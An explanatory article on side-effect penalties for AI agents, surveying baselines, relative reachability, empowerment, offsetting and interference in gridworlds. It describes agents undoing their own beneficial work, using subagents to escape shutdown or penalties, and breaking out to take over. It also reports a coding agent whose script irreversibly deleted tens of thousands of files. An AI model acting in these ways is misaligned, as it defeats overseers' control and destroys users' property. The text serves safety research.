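# Delayed and indirect effects in side-effect penalties and impact measures

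## What a side-effect penalty is, and which harms come late or through others

A side-effect penalty, which many papers call an impact measure or an impact regularizer, is a term that the designers of an AI agent subtract from the agent's reward. The penalty grows as the agent moves the world further from some point of comparison. Designers hope this will produce an agent that does its job and otherwise leaves things alone. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-author of several of the main papers, defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective.

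Research on such penalties goes back to the early 2010s. Most of it consists of formal arguments and experiments in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds where the agent moves between squares on a board. The idea is still in use now that many agents run on language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), for example, applies such a penalty to language-model agents whose favours to one team can harm an absent team.

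### An agent that works for reward

Side-effect penalties are part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward which actions to take. The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent receives the current state, which is a full description of its world, and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

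A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) used γ = 0.996 in its gridworlds, so a reward 100 steps away kept about two thirds of its value. With γ = 0.9, it would have kept less than 0.01%. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996. The discount factor can also be interpreted as the probability that the current task continues for another step, as it is in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020).

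The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. In a gridworld, the agent stays on its square while conveyor belts keep moving and people keep walking about. Krakovna conceded on the AXRP podcast that the notion is less clear outside toy worlds. For example, if a robot stops moving its motors while carrying a heavy box, that does not usefully count as doing nothing.

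### Why designers want a penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since going round takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. The agent gives no weight to things the reward leaves out, so it may wreck them for even a tiny gain on the task.

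In practice designers patch the reward by hand each time they see something go wrong. Krakovna and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this is tedious and does nothing about harms that the designer neither foresaw nor observed. Their second example is a program that should remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily.

The case for one general penalty rests on two claims by Amodei and colleagues. They argue that side effects are similar across very different tasks (for example, knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot paints or cleans), and that random disruption does harm on average because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) build on this in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They split the reward a designer ought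 to write into a task part and an environment part, which covers how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task. The task part is fairly easy to get right. A penalty on large changes stands in for the environment part, and they call it a coarse approximation, which seems fair.

### The formula

At each step the agent receives

total reward = task reward − λ · d(actual state, baseline state)

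The baseline state is the state of the world that the actual state is compared with. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two as a number. The penalty weight λ, zero or greater, sets how much that number counts against the task.

A designer could instead impose a hard rule, such as forbidding the agent from doing anything irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain why they prefer to subtract a penalty. In one, an agent must get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so the hard rule would forbid the omelette however much the agent's owner wanted it. A penalty can treat the two cases differently, because the agent gains very little by breaking the vase but fails its task if it doesn't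 break the eggs.

Suppose the agent loses 2 points of task reward by going round the vase, breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 0.5, and the penalty applies once. The agent goes round if 0.5 × λ is more than 2, which means λ is above 4. Suppose also that the omelette is worth 10 points and the broken eggs count as 0.5. The agent cooks if 0.5 × λ is less than 10, which means λ is below 20. Any λ between 4 and 20 therefore gives the right behaviour in both cases.

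The common way to find that range of λ, which Krakovna described on AXRP, is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent begins to do something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may jump straight from an idle agent to a dangerous one. Krakovna agreed. Her team had found a range of workable values in one gridworld with a movable box, but she did not know whether richer worlds would have one. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, which no designer has in practice. Turner and colleagues offer a looser guide, treating λ as an expression of how much the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong.

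### Two separate choices

The formula does not specify which baseline to use or how to measure deviation from it. Krakovna and colleagues treated these as independent choices and tested every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures to find out which choice caused which fault. Much of the later literature also treats the two choices separately.

To compare the baselines, suppose the agent has just taken its tenth action. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was before the first action. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken ten no-ops instead. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken the same first nine actions and then a no-op. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still compares these three baselines and chooses the stepwise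 one.

A baseline describes what happens by default, good or bad, rather than what ought to happen. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), clarifies this in the discussion below *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. If a person dies in a world where nobody switched the agent on, that death is not part of the agent's impact. Comparing outcomes with the baseline is meant to filter out changes that the agent did not cause.

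The designer has to choose which differences the deviation measure counts. Simple distance between two descriptions of the world is inadequate because it depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is constant under one description and always changing under another. Size alone can also mislead. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may well choose a reaction that releases a small amount of poisonous waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The two best-known measures are based on the agent's options. Relative reachability counts how much harder other states have become to reach, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) counts changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of goals it was not assigned.

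Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add a third ingredient, which the formula leaves implicit: a model of the world good enough to predict what an action will lead to. An agent hardly needs such a model to foresee that a vase will shatter on contact, but it depends heavily on one to foresee harms that come late or through others.

### Harm that comes late, and harm that comes through something else

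A delayed effect is a consequence of an action that appears only after further time steps. Krakovna and colleagues give the standard example, in which an agent puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt. The vase is still whole one step later, but two steps after the action it reaches the end of the belt and breaks.

When the agent acts, the vase is still intact and has only moved slightly, so a measure based only on the present state gives little penalty. When the vase breaks, the agent may be standing still. Its action at that step is then a no-op, the one action that should carry no penalty. The penalty is computed separately at each step, but the harm happens at a later step than the decision that caused it.

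Penalizing damage only once it appears may be good enough when the delay is two steps, but discounting shrinks a late penalty just as it shrinks a late reward. If each step lasts a second, a week is more than 600,000 steps, and at γ = 0.996 a penalty that far off is effectively zero. The task may also end before the damage appears. Episodes in the gridworld experiments commonly last 20 steps, so damage at step 21 is not penalized.

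The alternative is to predict the damage and penalize the agent for it at the moment of the action, which requires a world model. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what no-ops would lead to. Nobody has such a model of the real world, and even with a very good one, it is unclear how far to trace an action's effects. Naiff and Goel observe that lifting a finger can alter the weather, and can change who is born by delaying a conception by seconds. They propose counting only effects that the agent could have predicted. That seems right, but it makes the penalty depend on how well the agent predicts.

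An indirect effect is a consequence that an agent causes through another agent, a program or a machine. Suppose an agent whose job is to keep a computer tidy writes a short program that will delete a folder of files next week. At first, the only change is a few lines of text on a disk. A week later, the program deletes the files. By then the agent may be busy with other work, or its owner may have switched it off. To count the loss against the agent, a penalty has to link the deletion to the step at which the agent wrote the program.

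The two categories overlap. The file-deleting program does its harm both late and through something else, and so does a conveyor belt, since it is a machine. But the belt was running before the agent arrived and would have run the same way without it, while the program exists only because the agent made it. Being able to build things that act by themselves gives an agent a way around some penalties that it would not have with only a belt.

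Harm that an agent causes through a program can be immediate. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (September 2026) relays a developer's account of the coding agent Claude Code, whose task was to rebuild a mirror copy of a project. The existing script could not refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script. Its safeguard for linked folders covered only the top level, and it removed 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 were recovered from an older copy. The other 48,218 were gone within 103 seconds, along with parts of the version history that might have brought them back. If the script had been on a timer, the case would closely match the textbook example.

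An agent's action can also have effects through other people. On AXRP, Krakovna discussed an agent that serves Charlie apricots for breakfast, although he wants biscuits, because it has worked out that the apricots will change how he votes. By any measure, the breakfast itself barely changes the present state. A penalty that ignores such long causal chains gives the agent an incentive to get its way through them, but Krakovna expected that counting them would create other odd incentives, and she had no settled answer.

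So for every proposal, we should ask whether it penalizes the agent for harm that comes late or through others, and whether doing so makes the agent behave worse in some other way.

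## 2012 to 2017: comparing the world with and without the AI

The first proposals did well on the first count and badly on the second. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute suggested in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) that an AI should lose more reward the more the future with it differs from the future without it.

The agent in the post is a "master" AI whose only action is to write the source code of a second AI, the "disciple". The code travels down a wire, and there is a small chance that a random event erases it. Before choosing what to write, the master predicts the future if the code arrives and if it is erased, and the penalty is the difference between the two predictions. In Armstrong's example, the master gets reward for each paperclip up to a thousand, and the disciple roams an open factory to make them. So this early penalty covered everything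 that a subagent does and whatever follows from it.

### Two futures

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, dropped the second AI and developed the idea more fully. Their formula is the usual task reward minus λ times a penalty R. The signal that turns the AI on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. There is therefore a real possibility that the AI never comes on, and the AI can make predictions about that case.

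The designers then choose a huge number of variables that describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. For every combination v of values, the AI estimates how probable v is if the AI is on, and how probable v is if it is off. The penalty is the largest gap between the two:

R = max over v of |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|

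Taking the maximum can miss a large change that is spread over many outcomes. If the world could end up in any of a million equally likely combinations without the AI, and in any of a million entirely different ones with it, no single probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is almost zero. Armstrong's 2012 post instead adds up the differences in probability, which gives 2, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" alternatives to the maximum but don't work one out. They also want the task reward to be bounded and the penalty unbounded, so that no success at the task can outweigh a disaster. This R can never exceed 1, so λ would have to be larger than the highest possible task reward.

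Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world where the AI was never turned on, which differs slightly from the inaction baseline of later work. Lindner and colleagues point out that an idle agent can still affect its surroundings by being there, whereas an AI that was never turned on cannot. Armstrong and Levinstein deal with this by sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't tell whether it is on. Any visible difference then comes from what the AI decides to do.

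This kind of comparison captures delayed effects without any added mechanism. In the example of the program that deletes a folder of files next week, one variable could record whether the folder exists a month from now. If the AI expects a 99% chance that the folder will exist without the program and a 1% chance with it, that variable alone shows a gap of 0.98. The gap doesn't depend on whether the AI is still on when the files disappear, or on whether it deletes them itself or through a program. Discounting doesn't shrink the gap either, because the AI counts it against the whole plan when it chooses. The method does require a variable that would register the loss and an AI that can foresee it.

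Another version in the same paper measures impact further in the future. Armstrong and Levinstein reason that if nobody today can tell whether a certain person lived in London in the 19th century, that person probably had very little impact. They imagine an ideal reasoner who receives random pieces of data about the world at a later date, say, 50 years from now. The measure is the share of the data that this reasoner needs before one answer to "was the AI on?" looks ten times as likely as the other. If the AI had remade the world, a few pieces would be enough. A small share means a large impact, so the penalty has to rise as the share falls (the paper's formula, subtracted as written, would do the reverse). This version works well for lasting effects but poorly for harm that leaves few traces.

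### Small acts in a chaotic world

Comparing whole futures is a problem because any change, however small, affects them. Armstrong's 2012 post gives the example that if a garden plant had been a different species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions eight minutes later. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences soon grow into large ones. A measure that compares exact worlds therefore gives a huge number for every action, even a harmless one.

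Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explains in Arbital's encyclopedia page *Low impact* that if every action carries the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which action the AI chooses. The AI might still pass its tests first, because an AI with a crude model of the world would expect most things to stay as they are, and would act cautiously. It would stop being cautious once it learned enough physics to see that its every act disturbs everything, and by then it might be too clever for anyone to shut down. Since the weather is going to change anyway, such an AI would receive no extra penalty for steering a hurricane towards a particular place.

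The first part of Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to describe the world only through coarse variables, ignoring details such as the positions of individual atoms. Two worlds count as the same if all the variables match. They think it would take millions or even billions of variables to constrain a very capable AI, since it could otherwise gain power without disturbing any of them. Even then, the measure has to stop the AI before it takes over, because afterwards it could set the variables to any values it liked.

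The second part is to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. The apricot breakfast from the AXRP podcast comes from this paper, where the voter is unpredictable and the election very close. The apricots decide the result, but the AI could not have predicted this before breakfast, and each candidate's chances were the same whatever was served. The AI therefore receives no penalty. If it had worked out what the apricots would do, as in Krakovna's version, the probabilities would differ and it would be penalized.

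The AI has to estimate each probability before subtracting. If it estimated the difference between the two actual worlds directly, it would know that some hurricane will strike in a different place because of it, even without knowing where, so the estimated difference would be large.

Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the 2012 post, defended this step in the comments. Suppose a hurricane forms whenever an odd number of a million small events occur, and a sneeze is one of them. Then the sneeze always changes whether a hurricane forms. But if just one of the other events is as random as a coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze. Milder uncertainty has nearly the same effect. If the AI is 99% sure about each of 1,000 other independent events, the sneeze shifts its estimate of that chance by 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion.

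I think this is a good answer for effects that nobody can predict. A commenter called wedrifid replied with an example of an effect that the AI can predict. Someone asks the AI whether a certain program will ever stop running. The true answer is yes, and it amounts to a proof that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Answering changes the world a great deal, and refusing may be worse, because it shows how important the question was. Armstrong and Levinstein concede a similar problem, which is that news of an AI's action might by itself influence economic policy and the future of AI research. In that case no value of λ is safe, and the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

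Lindner and colleagues restated the dilemma in 2021 for the penalties that came later. In a chaotic environment, the agent does nothing unless λ is small, but then the penalty hardly restrains it, because the penalty can't separate real harm from ordinary chaotic change. How bad this is depends on which actions set off the chaos. A heavy penalty barely interferes with the agent's work if only firing a weapon sets it off, but it stops the agent from working if simply moving around does. Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse variables solve the problem, because weather affects coarse variables too, and an advanced AI might replace its designers' variables with finer ones.

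Their argument is about comparing states. It has less force against comparing probabilities, where unpredictable differences cancel out, but it regains some as the AI gets better at predicting. Lindner and colleagues note that making the AI worse at predicting is no solution, because it needs its predictions to avoid doing harm. Yudkowsky also worries that if the penalty depends on what the AI can foresee, the AI might release a poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. A coarse variable, such as the number of poisonings in a city, would deal with that case if someone had thought to include it.

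### Effects that no single AI causes

A penalty on all large effects also rules out large effects that people want. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid on course for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. An AI with their penalty would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. Armstrong had described a similar case earlier, with a comet and a laser on the moon, in *Reduced impact AI* (Armstrong, 2013).

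Their solution uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's task is to give the correct x-coordinate for the laser, and Bob's is to give the correct y-coordinate. Alice's goals and penalty concern only futures in which Bob is off. In those futures nobody supplies a y-coordinate, so the laser misses whatever Alice does, and giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact. Alice therefore gives it, even if Bob is almost certainly on. Bob does the same for the same reason. When both AIs are on, the laser hits the asteroid. The penalty still rules out actions such as escaping and taking over, which would have a large impact even if the other AI were off.

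The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can move around and notice each other. Vanessa Kosoy raised another problem in a comment on the paper's announcement, *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (Armstrong, 2017). An AI that has to work out the physics for itself might find a "correct" coordinate that influences the world in an unintended way.

The designers want the combined effect here, but the penalty would be calculated the same way if that effect were harmful. If one AI publishes half of the recipe for a poison and another AI publishes the rest, each can have a penalty of zero under the same rule. Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known problems, since many AIs that each have a low impact could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but admit that this is a patch that does not address the next problem of its kind.

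The Arbital page describes a related case, which Yudkowsky credits to Armstrong. Two AIs share a task, and if one stops working, the other takes over all of it. Each AI can conclude that its own impact is nearly zero because the task will get done whether or not it acts. An AI could even create this situation by building its own backup.

The two cases fail for opposite reasons. Suppose the full effect has a size of 100, and each AI counts only the difference its own action makes as its impact.

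| | If the other AI is off | If the other AI is on |
|---|---|---|
| Laser: both AIs needed | 0 | 100 |
| Backup: either AI is enough | 100 | 0 |

Whichever column the designer uses, the penalty misses one of the cases. Penalizing each AI by the larger of its two numbers would cover both, but with n other AIs the designer would have to consider 2^n combinations of which are on and which are off.

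### Curing cancer and keeping the death rate steady

In the comments on the 2012 post, Yudkowsky first objected that the penalty would make an AI do more, because it would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its own butterfly effects and push the world back towards the path it would have taken without the AI. In another comment's example, an AI answers a question and makes the user sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, so the AI breaks out and destroys Florida itself, in the way most like a hurricane.

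Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing. If the task reward lies between 0 and 1, no plan with a penalty above 1 is worth carrying out, so designers only need a measure that gives massive nanotechnology a penalty above 1. I find this convincing for a plan the AI chooses in advance. It works less well if the AI acts, learns of an effect it hadn't foreseen and then recalculates. By then, doing nothing also carries a penalty, and cleaning up may carry a smaller one.

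On the Arbital page this became the problem of offsetting, where an AI undoes the results of its own earlier actions to bring the world back towards the baseline. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that cures cancer and then kills people to keep the number of deaths per year where it was. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a milder example, in which an AI builds a house for its operator and then keeps the operator out, because years of living there would affect the operator's career and the local economy. In both examples the AI has already completed its task, and the benefits that should follow count only as impact. Experimenters later produced the same behaviour in a gridworld with a conveyor belt.

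The comparison lets the penalty cover delayed harm by counting all effects that come late or through other people, including good ones, and this leads to offsetting. Taylor and colleagues suggest using the causal structure of the AI's world model to exempt whatever follows from completing the task, such as someone living in the house. But a badly built house may collapse later, as they point out, and that also follows from completing the task. Yudkowsky's counterexample is an AI that paints cars pink with tiny machines that keep copying themselves. An exemption broad enough to let owners enjoy their pink cars would also cover the machines, so some delayed harm would again go unpenalized.

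Armstrong and Levinstein propose a partial remedy that Taylor and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose an AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and if the AI is off, a random process picks one instead. The owners make an announcement if their stock beats all the others, and the penalty compares only futures in which they make that announcement. The owners get rich in those futures with or without the AI, so the AI has nothing to gain by making them poor again. The remedy works only if success is possible without the AI, and here the chance is 1 in 1,000. For a cancer cure, a random message would have to happen to contain the cure, which is so improbable that the AI would learn very little from the comparison.

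### The first worries about subagents

Armstrong argues in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) that subagents undermine many ways of controlling an AI. Switching off the original AI achieves little if its subagents keep running. If the designers limit how much computing the AI may use, it can stay within that limit while building a subagent that isn't bound by it.

Armstrong thinks that subagents are almost impossible to define, which makes it hard to ban them. A subagent could be a company, an employee, a thousand scraps of code on different computers, or a pile of rocks with water running through it that works as a slow computer. Armstrong's best attempt at a definition was an intelligence that plans and reacts to events, but the AI would then build something that doesn't react in the way the definition specifies. *Tackling the subagent problem* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example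 of a rule that forbids the AI from having much influence on the world if the AI itself were to stop. This rule gives the AI an incentive to build powerful subagents that would carefully undo their earlier influence if anyone destroyed the AI.

Penalties based on the whole future do not need to define a subagent. They allow subagents but count whatever difference the subagents make, just as the 2012 post counted the disciple's. Armstrong considered the version based on leaving no trace the most promising, because a surviving subagent would be a trace. He also warned that this might not be robust, because the subagents would still exist and could exploit any loophole in the definition of influence. In 2020 he described such a loophole in later penalties.

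To extend the laser scheme to robots that can see each other, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI writing a subagent's code around general rules such as "don't take over the world". The AI would derive these rules by considering only futures in which the other AI is off. A rule like "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" has a low impact in all of those futures. They found no easy way to exclude such rules.

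### Penalizing influence

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing an agent for being able to cause large effects, whether or not it does. For example, a cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. This approach is attractive for delayed harm because the penalty applies when the agent acquires the means to cause harm, before any damage occurs.

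The measure they discuss is empowerment, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's possible future actions can carry about the state that results:

empowerment = max I(future actions; future state)

Here I stands for mutual information, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When the results of actions are deterministic, empowerment equals log₂ of the number of different states the agent could bring about. An agent in a locked room has little empowerment, and a key gives it more. Researchers usually reward empowerment to encourage exploration, but Amodei and colleagues would penalize it.

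"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains why penalizing empowerment wouldn't quite work. An agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes has only one bit of empowerment. But if someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum, because every sequence of actions leaves a different record. With four possible moves and ten steps, there are 4^10 sequences, or 20 bits, even if the only effect is what gets written down. The measure therefore depends on how finely the agent's actions divide up and get recorded, and hardly at all on how much they matter. If we replaced the button with a dial that had 1,024 settings and stayed where the agent left it, the measure would rise from one bit to ten, even if every setting but one left the power on.

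A penalty on empowerment can also encourage damage. An agent can reduce its influence by breaking a vase, because it can then no longer choose to break it later. The penalty also handles the file-deleting program badly, because empowerment counts only what the agent's own future actions could change. Once the program is running and the agent can't stop it, the agent can no longer affect what happens to the files, so they add nothing to the penalty.

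## 2018: how the choice of baseline makes agents interfere or undo their work

In June 2018, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues published the first version of *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, which penalized an agent for losing options rather than for having influence. They tested this measure with different baselines on small gridworlds. The starting-state baseline made agents interfere with other people, and the inaction baseline could make them undo their own success.

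### Counting lost options

Some earlier methods penalized an agent for losing the ability to return to its starting state. This penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without increasing it. An agent making an omelette incurs the full penalty when it cracks the first egg, and could then wreck the kitchen without further penalty.

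Relative reachability looks at every state the world could be in and averages how much harder those states have become to reach:

d(actual; baseline) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can reach s from x. The first version of the paper used the total instead of the average, which only rescales λ. Taking the maximum with 0, known as truncation, counts only losses, so an agent can't make up for one lost state by making another easier to reach.

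R comes in two forms. Undiscounted reachability is the agent's best chance of ever getting to s. In a world without randomness, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. Discounted reachability also accounts for time, so a state N steps away gets γ^N, which is about 0.90 for ten steps with γ = 0.99. The discounted form therefore penalizes changes that the agent could reverse with some effort, which the undiscounted form ignores.

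A room with two vases has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. An agent that starts with both vases intact can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. If it also breaks the other, it can no longer reach a third, and the penalty rises to 3/4.

The penalty grows with each broken vase, but each adds half as much as the one before. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them gives a penalty of 1 − 2^(−k), so the first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. Breaking one vase therefore gets about half the penalty of breaking a hundred, but breaking ten gets almost the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others based on human feedback, which could correct this if the weights were good.

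Their Box world shows the advantage of relative reachability over a plain irreversibility penalty. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per move, and a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. Pushing it to the side takes two more moves but leaves it movable. On either route the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. A penalty for losing access to that state is therefore the same for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one. With relative reachability, the agent pushed the box to the side for any λ between 0.05 and 2.

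The calculation requires a complete list of states and the reachability between every pair of them, which is feasible in a gridworld but in almost no other environment. For larger environments, Krakovna and colleagues propose using a set of representative states that the agent knows.

### The Sushi world

Only the agent moves anything in the Box world, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same there. The Sushi world adds a conveyor belt, which makes the two baselines differ. A dish of sushi moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent can push the dish off the belt by stepping into its square. In the 2018 version, the agent gets no reward for anything.

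At the start, the agent can reach many states that contain sushi, but after the person has eaten, it can reach none of them. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for this loss as if it had destroyed the dish itself. The agent therefore pushes the dish off the belt, and the person goes hungry. This is interference, meaning that the agent stops a process it did not cause only to keep its penalty low.

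Krakovna and colleagues also worked through a five-state version by hand, in which the agent has a goal to reach and moving the dish reduces its reward by m. They used discounted reachability and summed the reachability losses without averaging. With the starting-state baseline and γ close to 1, the agent's reward falls by about m + 4λ if it puts the dish away and then reaches the goal, and by about 7λ if it lets the person eat. The agent therefore takes the dish away whenever λ is more than a third of m, so raising λ to make the agent more cautious makes it more likely to interfere. With the inaction baseline, the person eats in the comparison world too. Leaving the dish alone reduces the agent's reward by λ, and moving it reduces the reward by more than m + 2λ, so the agent leaves the dish alone whatever the value of λ.

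Turner and colleagues point out that the starting-state baseline rests on the assumption that people have arranged the present state of the world to suit themselves, while the inaction baseline rests on the assumption that they have set up suitable processes, such as a conveyor belt that brings someone lunch. The second assumption is usually better, since even the movement of a clock's hands is a departure from the starting state.

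Researchers found examples of interference before they had a definition of it. By the definition Krakovna gave on AXRP, a penalty avoids interference if an agent with no task reward does best by following the baseline policy, which here means doing nothing. Any other behaviour must come from the penalty. Her proof that a penalty can meet this condition covers only worlds without randomness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone walks in and eats the sushi. An inaction baseline that averages over both possibilities gives each state with uneaten sushi a reachability of 0.9. If the person eats the sushi, the actual reachability of those states falls to 0. The agent is penalised for the 0.9 shortfall in each one, so it again has a reason to stop the person from eating.

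The designer wants a comparison with the particular course of events in which this person came in. Krakovna's partial solution fixes the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, so that these events are the same in the actual world and the baseline. The real world has no seed to fix, and she did not find the solution satisfying.

### The Vase world

The Vase world has the same belt, but it carries a vase that falls off the end and breaks. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. We want it to do that and then leave the vase alone.

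With the inaction baseline, the vase is broken in the comparison world because nobody rescued it, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Krakovna and colleagues first tried a simple penalty that measures how far the positions of the agent and the vase are from those in the baseline. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points and put the vase back to be smashed. This is the offsetting that Yudkowsky had warned about. Lowering λ didn't help, because the agent rescued the vase and put it back when λ was below a certain value, and never touched the vase when λ was above it.

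The 2018 results for all three worlds follow. Relative reachability is undiscounted here, and "return to start" is the older penalty on irreversibility.

| Measure | Baseline | Box | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Safe | Interferes | Safe |
| Distance | Inaction | Unsafe | Safe | Puts vase back |
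| Distance | Starting state | Unsafe | Interferes | Safe |
| Return to start | Starting state | Unsafe | Interferes | Safe |

Relative reachability with the inaction baseline seemed to solve the problem, since it passed every test. It passes the Vase test because it uses undiscounted reachability and truncation. After the rescue, the agent could still break the vase, so it can reach every state that it could reach from the baseline. Without discounting, this counts as no loss of reachability, and truncation leaves out the gain from having an intact vase. The penalty is therefore zero, so the agent has nothing to offset.

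Discounting removes this protection. The state with a broken vase is zero steps from the baseline, which gives it a reachability of 1, but one step from the rescued state, which gives it a reachability of γ. The agent is therefore penalized λ(1 − γ) at every step while the vase stays whole, or 0.1 points per step with λ = 10 and γ = 0.99. If the agent loses 1 point for the movement needed to break the vase, it gains by breaking it whenever more than ten steps remain. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted this danger for long episodes in 2018.

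They tested it in a March 2019 revision of the paper. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of long-term reward for every pair of state and action. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated every run with 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired behaviour. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 in Sushi. With the inaction baseline, the discounted reachability penalties scored 0 in Vase. Each score is for the penalty weight λ that worked best, so a poor choice of λ can't explain the failures.

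One exception was undiscounted reachability with truncation, which still passed the Vase test for the reason above. Another was a plain penalty on unreachability in Sushi, which did not interfere even with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna explained on AXRP that this was a coincidence of the board's design. The agent can't restore the starting arrangement whatever it does, so the penalty stays constant and gives it no reason to interfere with the sushi. The closely related "return to start" penalty did interfere in the 2018 tests.

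Switching to the undiscounted form would be an easy way to prevent offsetting, but that form doesn't penalize reversible changes at all. In some of the 2018 runs, the agent accidentally knocked the sushi off the belt while exploring, then had no incentive to put it back because the baseline was still reachable. The agent would also receive no penalty for making a mess that would take someone a week to clear up.

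### Where the incentive to undo comes from

The task reward is part of the problem. Lindner and colleagues explain that designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt. But the purpose of the task is to keep the vase whole, which is a consequence of taking it off the belt. Designers can't reward every consequence, so the agent gets no reward for most of them, while the penalty counts them as deviations.

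Krakovna came to the same view. On AXRP she described an early version of the Vase world in which the agent kept putting the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. She stopped this by arranging the board so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. Rewarding the agent for every step with an intact vase would have removed both problems. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, doubted that this would work for larger tasks, because a cancer cure or a new internet is valuable for the countless things people later do with it. Krakovna agreed that specifying all those effects would be difficult and had no good answer.

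Delay makes offsetting more harmful. An agent that breaks the vase a moment after rescuing it leaves everyone where they would have been, but Naiff and Goel note that undoing a change made long ago can do severe harm, since other people may have made decisions that depend on it. If an agent builds a bridge and removes it ten years later to match the baseline, it strands everyone who moved to the far bank in the meantime.

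Yet the inaction baseline causes this problem for the same reason that it catches delayed harm. It never updates to include the effects of what the agent has done, whether harmful or helpful. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the baseline still contains an intact one, so the agent is penalized when the vase breaks and at every later step. It would be penalized in the same way for files that its program deletes next week, provided it was still running and collecting reward. A stepwise inaction baseline does include the effects of the agent's past actions, which removes the incentive to put the rescued vase back but makes delayed harm harder to catch.

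Under the inaction baseline, an agent also receives no penalty for harm that would have happened if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee on the seats, it receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too.

### Answering for what other people do

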